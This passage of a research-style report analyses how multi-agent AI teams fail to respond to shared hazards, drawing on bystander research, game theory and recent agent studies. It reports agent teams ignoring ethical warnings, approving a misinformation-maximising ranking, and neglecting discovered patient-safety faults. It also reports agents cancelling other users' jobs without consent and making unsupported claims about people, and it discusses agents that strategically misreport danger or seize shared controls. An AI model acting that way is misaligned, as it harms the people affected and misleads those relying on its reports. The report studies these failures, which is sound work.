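| Gemini 3.1 Pro, assistant questions | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, software issues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, assistant questions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, conversations | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

Mentioning an auditor made almost no difference in eight of the nine rows. Accuracy fell when the prompt reported agreement, and it usually fell less with five auditors than with two. This looks more like conformity than the bystander effect. The exception is GPT-5.4 with conversations, where one auditor with no opinion cut accuracy from 98 to 25 percent. The model adopted the wrong number in only 7 percent of those trials, so it mostly failed without endorsing another answer. It could really have been leaving the work to someone else.

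The design cannot fully separate the effect of having more auditors from the effect of their agreement, because no trial had a single auditor who endorsed the wrong number or several auditors who had no opinion.

GPT-5.4 sometimes found the right answer and then reported the wrong one. In the software-issue tests with two auditors, its reasoning scored 68 percent for citing the relevant log entries, but only 23 percent of its final answers were correct. In the water case, an agent might similarly read its own meter correctly as a warning, then drop the matter because the other five had called the sensor faulty.

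### Expecting someone else to act

People may also recognise a danger and still wait, because someone else could deal with it. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested this with students who talked over an intercom from separate rooms, where they couldn't see one another. One of the voices, a recording, seemed to have an epileptic seizure. By the end of the seizure, 85 percent of students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were.

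Darley and Latané explained this as diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because others share the duty. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a teaching chapter on the research, distinguishes diffusion of responsibility from social inhibition, in which uncertainty or other people's passivity delays help. The students were in separate rooms, so seeing others do nothing could not have delayed them.

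The other listeners were recordings too. If they had been real people who behaved like the students, the chance of at least one listener going for help would have been 86 percent with two listeners and 84 percent with five, even though each person was much less likely to act in the larger group.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, which *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) traces to Diekmann (1985). Each of n players can act by giving up c, and everybody is safe if at least one does. If nobody acts, each player loses b, which is more than c. So any player who was sure that the others would do nothing would act, unlike the agents that would not buy a laboratory test even then.

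Suppose that every player stays passive with the same probability, q. A player who acts pays c for certain. A player who waits loses b only if the other n − 1 players also wait, which has a probability of q^(n−1). In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, because otherwise every player would pick the better one:

c = b × q^(n−1), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody acts is q^n, which equals:

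(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table uses a cost of $200 and a loss of $1,000 per player, so c/b is 0.2.

| Players | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts | Group's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | $200 |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | $400 |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | $600 |
| 6 | 28% | 14% | $1,200 |
| 20 | 8% | 18% | $4,000 |

Each player expects to lose $200 however large the group is, because acting and waiting are equally good. The planner would have one player act, at a total cost of $200. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards c/b, or 20 percent.

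*Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies this reasoning to passers-by who could rescue an injured person while leaving a building. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that in laboratory experiments people volunteer less in larger groups, as predicted, but that, contrary to the prediction, larger groups do not usually fail more often. The estimates from the seizure experiment fit this pattern.

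The formula covers only the equilibrium in which all the players behave alike. In another equilibrium, one particular player acts and the others rely on that player. This costs the group only $200, but the players need to know who will act. The formula also assumes that players choose independently, while copies of one model often respond to the same prompt in the same way. If six copies always made the same choice and acted 28 percent of the time, nobody would act the other 72 percent of the time.

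### Teams that leave problems alone

Two studies of teams built from copies of one model found behaviour that resembles diffusion of responsibility. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal for a client whose business goal conflicted with ethics. The other two asked for software, one to recommend news articles and the other to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

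With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goal but worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ethics scores were lower by 0.48 for consulting, 0.14 for news and 0.15 for sepsis. Single agents refused consulting tasks more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the consulting gap. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost closed for consulting and sepsis but did not change for news. The GPT models showed no consistent gap.

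In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but other agents ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the senders. In one news team, an agent devised a ranking that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced ranking, but it approved the proposal without comment. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents check their own work less, although they infer this from transcripts and did not test it separately.

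*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the sepsis task. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program must catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95 percent already brings the average to $1,445.

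In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another. The table shows how much lower the teams' safety scores were than a single agent's. The safety score for sepsis is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis gap, in points | News gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (the most capable) | 59 | 3 |
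| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12–17 |

In the sepsis runs, single agents caught an estimated 24 percentage points more cases than teams across the models, and much of this gap seems to come from agents that found a problem but ignored it, explained it away or passed it to someone else. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had discovered that it was harming patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Adjusting for testing reduces the gap to 18 points, and adjusting for discovery as well reduces it to 17. Adding attempted repairs reduces it to 4 points, which is not statistically significant.

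These figures probably overstate how well the explanation works. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's final result, so it may have been more likely to identify neglect in the bad runs. A successful repair also raises the safety score almost by definition. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to improve the teams' performance. The table shows the estimated gains over an ordinary team on the sepsis task and how much of each gain the three recorded behaviours explain.

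| Change | Extra cases caught, in points | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| One named safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having a safety lead worked less consistently for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and combining it with a written specification was the most reliable approach. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, and neither did peer review, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

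This is roughly what the volunteer's dilemma predicts, because agents know who will act when one is named, but not when all are told they are responsible. But the job descriptions also differed. The lead had to make sure the finished system was safe, so it had a reason to test it. The others only had to fix problems they happened to see.

### Failing to notice

An agent that does nothing may have failed to find the problem rather than left it to others. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models on tasks that included needs nobody had been assigned to meet. In one, a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9 percent on Monday, when a colleague on leave is due to place an £18,640 order. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue and placed the order early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but never opened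 the queue, and protected only its own orders.

A closer study of six models found that in 88 of 91 failures, the agent never noticed the need. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Noticing depended partly on workload. Three leading models took the initiative in 92 percent of runs on quiet days and 72 percent on busy ones.

In the sepsis teams, by contrast, agents often left problems alone after finding them. Ownership may explain the difference. A coder who finds a fault in another coder's module can assume that the other will fix it, but there is nobody else to deal with an order whose owner is on leave. Reminding agents to take responsibility would do little for an agent that has not opened the right file.

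### Clues that nobody puts together

A group can also stay silent when everyone is attentive and willing to act, because no member has enough evidence alone. The six water agents were in this position when each saw one slightly odd figure on its own meter. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, the facts everyone has favour a wrong answer, the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the members, and nobody knows which of their own facts the others lack.

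In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and East Town through a tunnel, and that both have supplies or volunteers ready. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

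Li and colleagues gave three tasks to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. Both kinds of group did better after talking, but neither came close to how well they could do with all the facts from the start.

| Correct answers | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered facts, before discussion | 13% | 1% |
| Scattered facts, after discussion | 39% | 23% |
| All facts from the start | 60% | 73% |

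Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with scattered facts averaged 30.1 percent, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 percent. Most of the tasks came from an automatic process that kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them, so these figures do not measure how often groups fail on ordinary problems.

Li and colleagues made every agent put all its information in its first message, to test whether the agents had failed to share the facts or failed to use them. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4 to 93 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17 to 98 percent. The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them. Merely asking the agents to disclose everything was less effective, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 47 percent on the three original tasks.

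A lighter procedure also worked well, with GPT-4.1 reaching 80 percent accuracy. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence and remaining doubts before voting. A dissenting agent was less dependable. Adding one to a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 percent on the tasks used for that comparison.

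Larger groups seemed to benefit less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. This trend is uncertain because each group size was tested on different tasks, with only five for groups of seven, and groups of six improved more than groups of five.

Newer models are much better at getting missing facts from teammates. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, a teammate had the decisive fact but didn't realize it mattered, so the model had to keep asking. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 percent of these tests on average, while open-weight models passed 30 percent. Only one member of each team was the model under test, so the tests did not measure how well a whole group of such models would share information.

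### Whether diffusion of responsibility means the same thing in models

Darley and Latané had good grounds for blaming diffusion of responsibility, because all their students heard the same seizure and differed only in how many other people they thought were listening. The studies of agent teams also changed how much of the work each agent was assigned. A single agent had the whole sepsis task, while each coder in a team had one module. A coder that ignored a failing system may therefore have been following its instructions, regardless of what it expected the others to do.

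Srinivasan and colleagues use "diffusion of responsibility" to describe a pattern of behaviour in which an agent that would stop a harm when working alone lets the same harm happen when it has teammates. They also point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that takes too much initiative can cause harm of its own. The teams showed diffusion of responsibility by this definition, but we can't tell from that whether the cause was the same as in people.

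The auditor experiment is closer to the human one because the model had the same puzzle with or without an auditor. The model's accuracy hardly changed in eight of nine comparisons. But an auditor who checks the work afterwards differs somewhat from a colleague who could do it instead. A more direct test would give an agent the same alarm and instructions every time, but tell it that zero, one or four other agents had also received the alarm. If the agent reported the alarm less often as that number rose, a good explanation would be that it expected others to act. To test the effect of the other agents' apparent calm, an experimenter could keep their number fixed and vary whether they had seen the alarm and said nothing.

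Conflicting interests cannot explain most of these failures. The consulting teams, the software teams and the groups with scattered facts each had a shared goal but still missed or ignored warnings. If agents that serve separate users delay in a similar way, an experimenter would need to test the same agents with a shared goal to learn how much of the delay comes from their differing interests.

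## Factions with unequal stakes and separate principals

When each agent works for a different party, a group can fail because the parties want different things, even if every agent has seen the warning. The parties may disagree about who should pay, how soon to act, or whether the danger is real.

### Four ways for interests to diverge

Factions can differ in how rich they are, how much of their wealth a disaster would destroy, how much the response costs them, and how likely they think the disaster is. Each of these factors affects the most a faction would do to prevent the disaster.

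Suppose a faction in the collective-risk game has w units of money. It thinks that missing the target leads to disaster with probability p, and a disaster would destroy a share q of its money. If nobody pays, it expects to keep (1 − pq)w. If it pays c and the group reaches the target, it keeps w − c. So it will accept an agreement only if c is no more than pqw. If each unit of protection costs it k units of money, the most protection it will provide is:

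pqw / k

| Faction | Most protection it would provide |
|---|---|
| 40 units of money, two-in-three chance of disaster, 75% loss, cost of 1 per unit | 20 |
| The same, but with 48 units of money | 24 |
| The same, but with a 60% loss | 16 |
| The same, but with a cost of 2 per unit | 10 |
| The same, but it thinks the chance is one in three | 10 |

Six factions like the first, each willing to provide at most 20, could barely reach a target of 120. If one of them will provide only 16, it can block the agreement, because the other five will not make up the missing 4.

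The planner benchmark counts only the group's total payoff, so it does not determine whether the rich or the poor factions should pay. Wealth still matters for fairness. It also matters for feasibility when the poor cannot reach the target alone, because the rich can then block the group from reaching it.

Similarly, the faction most exposed to the harm has the strongest reason to contribute, but it may be exposed through no fault of its own, as the hospital is. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the risk that those who benefit most from a common good will carry too much of the burden. The least exposed faction can block a response if the group needs its help.

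Cost does matter to the planner, who would assign most of the work to the faction with the cheapest means of protection. A faction that finds the response expensive, such as the brewery, can delay it if its cooperation is needed.

Differences in the factions' beliefs don't change who should contribute, because the planner uses one probability based on everyone's evidence. A sceptical faction can still block an agreement, and new evidence could persuade it only if its doubts are sincere.

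### A faction that gains from delay

A faction can want the disaster averted and still want the group to wait. Suppose a test has confirmed that the water main is contaminated. As before, never closing the main would cost the six organisations $600,000, including $250,000 for the hospital. Closing it a day late would cause a tenth of that damage. The brewery has a batch in progress, so closing would cost it $60,000 today but only $20,000 tomorrow. Closing would cost each of the others $12,000 on either day. The table adds each organisation's share of the damage to its closing cost, in thousands of dollars.

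| | Close today | Close tomorrow | Never close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewery | 60 | 27 | 70 |
| Hospital | 12 | 37 | 250 |
| Each of the other four | 12 | 19 | 70 |
| Whole group | 120 | 140 | 600 |

The brewery saves $33,000 if the group waits until tomorrow, while the other five lose $53,000 between them. It cannot credibly threaten to block closure forever, because it would lose more that way than by closing today. But if the main closes only when everyone agrees, the brewery can block closure for a day by asking for a second test. Its request might look just like one from an agent with honest doubts. The others would gain by paying the brewery $40,000 to close today, if they could agree on such a contract.

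### Unequal wealth and non-binding pledges

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of unequal wealth with 240 students. They played the six-player game with €40 each, a target of €120 and a 50 percent chance of losing everything if the group missed it. The computer set each player's payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups, every player paid €2 per round, while in unequal groups three players paid €4 per round and the other three paid nothing. Every pool then held €36, but the unequal groups had three "poor" players with €28 left and three "rich" players with €40.

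If everybody then paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the group would reach the target. A rich player would keep €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid any more. A poor player would keep €14, the same as the expected amount if nobody paid any more. Splitting the remaining cost equally therefore gives the poor no expected gain. The rich can afford to offer more, since each could pay up to €20 and be no worse off than without an agreement.

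In half of the groups, players could twice announce how much they planned to pay. These pledges were not binding.

| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each condition had only ten groups, so the lower success of unequal groups without pledges could easily be chance. The evidence that pledges help is somewhat stronger, since 13 of 20 groups succeeded with them and 7 of 20 without, but it is still not conclusive. Players mostly kept their pledges; in the last three rounds, groups with unequal wealth pledged €32.6 on average and paid €31.8.

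In successful groups with unequal wealth, rich and poor players paid about the same over the whole game, including the payments the computer made. In failing groups, the rich paid €12.83 each and the poor €18.17. Successful and failing groups already differed in the first free round, when rich players paid an average of €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. As with the early payments in the uncertain-threshold game, this does not prove that early generosity persuaded the others.

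Players' views of fairness also depended on whether they were rich or poor. After the game, 90 percent of poor players but only 62 percent of rich players agreed that the rich should have paid more in the free rounds. Both sides could therefore want an agreement and propose terms they sincerely thought fair, but still fail to agree.

### When the poor have more to lose

Poorer parties often face the greater harm. *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019) separated wealth from exposure to harm in an experiment with 510 students. Each group of six had €240 in total and faced a two-in-three chance of disaster if it missed a €120 target.

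| Treatment | Players | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | all have €40 and would lose 75% | 38% |
| Unequal wealth | three have €48 and three have €32; all would lose 75% | 57% |
| Unequal loss | all have €40; three would lose 90% and three would lose 60% | 67% |
| Both | three have €48 and would lose 60%; three have €32 and would lose 90% | 59% |

Waichman and colleagues expected the opposite. They conclude that unequal exposure can help groups succeed, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 38 and 67 percent has a p-value of 0.06, and the other differences are less clear.

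The success rates measure groups' willingness to pay for safety, not whether they made the right choice. In the first three treatments, a group expects to keep €120 in total whether it reaches the target or nobody pays. In the last, it expects to keep €124.80 if nobody pays, so a planner who cared only about the expected total would choose that outcome. The ranking might have been different in a treatment where protection was clearly worthwhile.

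Players in successful groups largely ignored differences in exposure and paid nearly equal amounts. Those who would lose 60 percent of €40 paid about €19 each, and those who would lose 90 percent paid about €21. By the formula above, the less exposed should pay at most €16 and the more exposed up to €24, so the less exposed got a bad deal. When wealth differed, the rich paid about 60 percent of the total, in proportion to their money.

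Where the poor were also more exposed, selfish players of either type who ignored risk would have paid no more than €19.20 each, which was too little to reach the target. Most groups still reached it. But in an earlier experiment that Waichman and colleagues cite, success fell considerably when the poor faced the higher risk. Across these studies, inequality has no consistent effect on whether groups succeed, but it makes people look for a rule about who pays. A group can fail if its members settle on different rules.

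### When protection costs some parties more

In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) varied how much each player's contributions were worth, which is another way to make protection cheaper for some players than for others. In their threshold game, 554 people played in pairs for 20 rounds. Each pair received 48 coins per round, and both players earned 20 more if their contributions reached a target.

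In one version of the game, both players had 24 coins, but one player's coins counted triple, and the target was 48. The cheapest way to reach it was for the player with triple-value coins to give 16 and the other to give nothing. If each gave half, they would also reach 48 but spend 24 coins instead of 16. Giving half was the most common pattern in every version, so people often preferred an obvious split to a cheaper one.

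Pairs with unequal productivity reached the target about as often as pairs with no inequality. Pairs with unequal wealth succeeded less often, especially in the early rounds, whichever player was more productive. This result agrees with Tavoni's and conflicts with Waichman's. Wang and colleagues also found that inequality reduced success in groups of four, but those groups were unequal in both wealth and productivity.

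Without a target, cooperation depends on players' ability to reward and punish one another in later rounds. *Social dilemmas among unequals* gives a condition for this. Let e be a player's money per round, r the factor by which the game multiplies that player's contributions, n the number of players and δ the weight players give to the future. Player i has a reason to keep contributing everything if

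(δ/n) × (sum of r × e over the other players) ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n) × eᵢ

The left side is what player i would lose if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what the player saves by keeping the money now. The values from Wang and colleagues' two-player game show which player can block cooperation. With 24 coins each and a factor of 1.6, both players cooperate if δ is at least 0.25. If one has 36 coins and the other 12, the rich player needs a δ of at least 0.75, while the poor player needs only 0.08. If the rich player's factor also falls to 1.3 and the poor player's rises to 1.9, the poor player has too little to offer, and the rich player would need a δ above 1, which is impossible. Pairs in this last position contributed about 55 percent of their money, compared with about 70 percent in equal pairs.

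### Why warnings from a faction lose value

Agents can observe one another's payments, but they often have to rely on one another's reports about the danger. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such reports can convey when they are cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly change the sender's payoff and that nobody can check.

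Suppose the severity of the contamination is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the brewery's agent knows it. The other agents choose a response on the same scale and want it to match the severity. The brewery wants a response 10 points weaker. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen response and the one it prefers.

If the others believed exact figures, the brewery's agent would report 10 points less than the truth. If they allowed for this by adding 10, it would take off another 10. The others therefore can't rely on an exact report, but they can rely on a vaguer one. Suppose the agent says only whether the severity is above or below 70, and the others respond with the middle of the range, either 35 or 85. At a severity of exactly 70, the brewery wants a response of 60, halfway between the two. Below 70 it prefers 35 and above 70 it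 prefers 85, so its agent has no reason to lie.

The table shows the most informative reports possible as the two sides' preferences move apart. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the response and the severity.

| How much weaker a response the brewery wants | Different reports it can credibly make | Typical error in the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0 |
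| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 20 | 2 | 25 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 29 |

At a gap of 20, the only credible alarm is "above 90". At 25 or more, the agent's reports carry no information, so the group can ignore them. The hospital's agent wants a stronger response than the others do, so they will discount its alarms too. When the danger is serious, the response is therefore less accurate than either agent would like.

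Pledges can work better than reports about the danger. A rich player who will pay if others do wants them to know it, so honesty serves both sides. The brewery's agent, however, gains when others believe its false reports. The theory also assumes that senders are selfish, but some people and agents may tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the closest evidence on agents with separate principals. It compares a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has their own agent. The 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers merging code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and people placing a shared order or booking. The table gives results for two of the five models, with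 teams whose agents could exchange messages.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

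In the shared orders, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did.

Teams stalled in two of the settings. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the clinic, helping an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. When Opus 5's teams missed a patient's deadline, they had usually booked the patient for a later day. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a place on a waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department.

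The coordinator received every user's request directly, while the teams had to pass information between agents, so competing loyalties may not be the only reason the teams did worse. In the shared orders, the request had reached the agent placing the order in at least 94 percent of cases, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked ordering until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran them without the rule.

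The clinic results also suggest that loyalty is not the main cause. Even though each agent still worked for one patient, the success rate of Opus 5's teams rose from 71 to 95 percent when the agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on what they heard from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. To isolate the effect of competing interests, researchers would need to run the same separate agents with a shared goal.

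Some behaviour looks like conflict. GPT and Qwen agents sharing the computing budget stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, probably because an agent was at least setting priorities, so a measure of total value would reward interference.

Agents also made claims about people that their information did not support, in 58 percent of Opus 5's team runs on shared orders and 53 percent of Sonnet 5's. Opus 5 identified these claims in both models' runs, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones. They also did not show that the claims served the agents' own users, so this is not yet evidence of the strategic misreporting that Crawford and Sobel described. The users were competing for a scarce resource rather than facing a common disaster,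 which would have given them more reason to cooperate.

### Personas that outweigh payoffs

Many experiments create conflict by giving each agent a persona. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether agents follow their personas or their payoffs. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly. Some agents got a description of their role's motives, while others got only the role's name and an instruction to act strategically. Some agents saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, while others had to infer the payoffs from a story.

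Of the 53 scenarios, 41 rewarded environmentally friendly choices. The other 12 had payoffs that discouraged them, for example by making pollution seven times more profitable than usual. The table shows how often the agents' choices formed a Nash equilibrium.

| Model | Pollution pays: persona, payoffs shown | Pollution pays: no persona, payoffs shown | Green choices pay: no persona, payoffs hidden | Green choices pay: no persona, payoffs shown |
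|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | near 0% | 65% | 96% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | near 0% | 90% | 96% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 98% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 98% | 50% |

Agents given personas almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see that it was profitable. The industrialist persona did not make the group pursue profit either.

The last column complicates the claim that removing personas makes agents follow payoffs. In scenarios where green choices had the higher payoff, showing Qwen2.5-32B the payoffs cut its success from 96 to 17 percent. An agent that understood the payoffs should have done well in both kinds of scenario. Qwen may have switched from habitually choosing green to habitually choosing whatever sounded selfish, which would score well in the 12 scenarios where polluting had the higher payoff and badly in the other 41.

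The measure is also strict, because all four choices have to fit together. If each agent independently followed its payoff half of the time, all four would do so in only 6 percent of games. An activist that always campaigned could be enough to bring the score near zero, so such a score does not prove that every agent ignored its payoffs.

These are small models, well behind the current best, and newer ones may read payoff tables better. Weak arithmetic less easily explains their sensitivity to wording. Across seven versions of the personas, the same scenario produced more than two different outcomes on average, although the payoffs never changed.

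### Negotiations that end without agreement

A persona can also produce negotiation that is convincing but makes no progress. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents, each with a private list of goals and limits, bargain over a regulation for up to 15 turns. In one scenario, a grid authority, manufacturers, data centres, utilities and essential services negotiated who should lose power first in an emergency. The authority would decide anything they left unresolved.

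Without a structured notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. Switching on the models' reasoning modes made no difference. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 agents made a counter-proposal on every turn. In the power scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 agents softened their positions in 93 percent of their 15 runs, and no two runs took the same path, but none ended in agreement. An observer who read only the messages might have thought these agents were close to a deal.

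When agents kept private notes on the concessions each side had made and the issues still open, 141 of 180 runs reached agreement. Giving them a summary of similar information did not help. Andric ran simple scripted negotiators under the same rules. Those that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, while those that conceded only in response to another negotiator's concession never did.

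The scripted runs show that agreement was possible, but not that it was in the parties' interests. Andric's scenarios have no numerical payoffs, and waiting for the authority to rule carries no penalty. An agent that expects a favourable ruling may be right to hold out, so we cannot tell whether the 314 failures were paralysis or sound bargaining. Andric notes that real negotiations over US regulations reach full consensus about a third of the time, so a simulation that almost never does is probably a poor guide to human negotiators, whatever the agents' interests were.

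### Putting the conflict into the payoffs

A brewery persona may make an agent act like a stereotypical brewery without giving it the interests of the particular brewery it represents. To create a real conflict, an experimenter has to build it into the payoffs and then check that the payoffs affect behaviour. One check is to keep the brewery's description but give its agent the hospital's losses. If the agent's choices don't change, it is following the description. Another is to test the agent with scripted partners, so that its best choice is known, before putting it in a group. Without such checks, the experimenter can't rule out that a group deadlocked because its members sounded like opponents, rather than because their interests conflicted.

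One reply is that real delegates follow roles too. A trade negotiator may defend a national position long after a compromise would have served the country better. Manoranjan and Gaikwad suggest that treating agents as payoff maximisers may be the wrong model where people disagree about values. The students in Waichman's experiment did not maximise their payoffs either, since the less exposed paid more than was in their own interest. But they were spending their own money and following a norm of equal payment, so their choices are weak evidence about people who act for somebody else.

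Some apparent role-following may also be a response to payoffs the experimenter left out. A delegate who concedes might lose a job or a reputation. If those losses matter, they belong in the delegate's payoffs, separately from the principal's.

How much the reply matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the aim is to predict how human delegates behave, an agent that follows its role may be realistic, but only a comparison with people can show this. *Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* makes that comparison in a climate-finance game between companies and investors, with separate games for language model agents, human participants, profit-driven learning programs and a central planner. The language model agents cooperated in ways that resembled people, and they coordinated and even colluded when they could communicate. They often needed explicit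 numerical help to reason reliably. Their behaviour also depended on how the prompt framed the situation, so they may resemble people under one wording but not under another.

If an agent will act for a real principal, its reasons matter as well as how closely its behavior matches that of human delegates. An agent that resists closing the main because the brewery it represents would lose a batch will stop resisting when the others offer to cover the loss. If it resists because breweries in its training text usually oppose regulators, it may keep resisting despite the offer, and the brewery will lose money along with everyone else.

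## When agents overreact or turn on each other

A deadlocked group does too little about a hazard, but groups can also do too much. Escalation here can mean that the whole group responds too strongly to the hazard, that one faction takes a drastic step on everyone's behalf, or that the factions start to harm each other.

In the water case, all six agents might agree to close the main over a reading that is almost certainly a sensor fault. The hospital's agent might close it without asking anyone. Or the brewery's agent might lock the others out of the valve controls because it fears they will cut off its supply. The planner would sometimes close the main too, so agents that do so, together or alone, may be making the right decision, but a fight over the controls protects nobody. A single escalation score that adds these actions together would mix good decisions with bad ones.

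### One mistaken agent is enough

When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts as soon as its most alarmed member thinks it should. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes groups act too often, even when nobody is selfish. If each of six agents has a 10 percent chance of wrongly favouring a harmful action, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

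The curse can cancel the benefit of having more information. Suppose the chance of contamination is 10 percent before anyone looks at a meter. Each agent's meter sounds an alarm 60 percent of the time if the water is contaminated and 10 percent if it is clean. As before, closing the main costs the group $120,000 and contamination costs it $600,000, but now there is no time for a laboratory test. Closing is worthwhile once the chance of contamination passes 20 percent. One alarm raises it to 40 percent, so an agent that cares only about the group would close the main as soon as its own meter sounded.

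| Rule for closing the main | Group's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never close | $60,000 |
| Close if one chosen agent's meter gives an alarm | $42,000 |
| Close if any of the six meters gives an alarm | $63,000 |
| Close if at least two do | $26,000 |
| Close if at least three do | $22,000 |
| Close if at least four do | $34,000 |

Six agents that each act on their own meter do slightly worse than they would with no meters. The planner, which sees all six meters, would wait for three alarms before acting.

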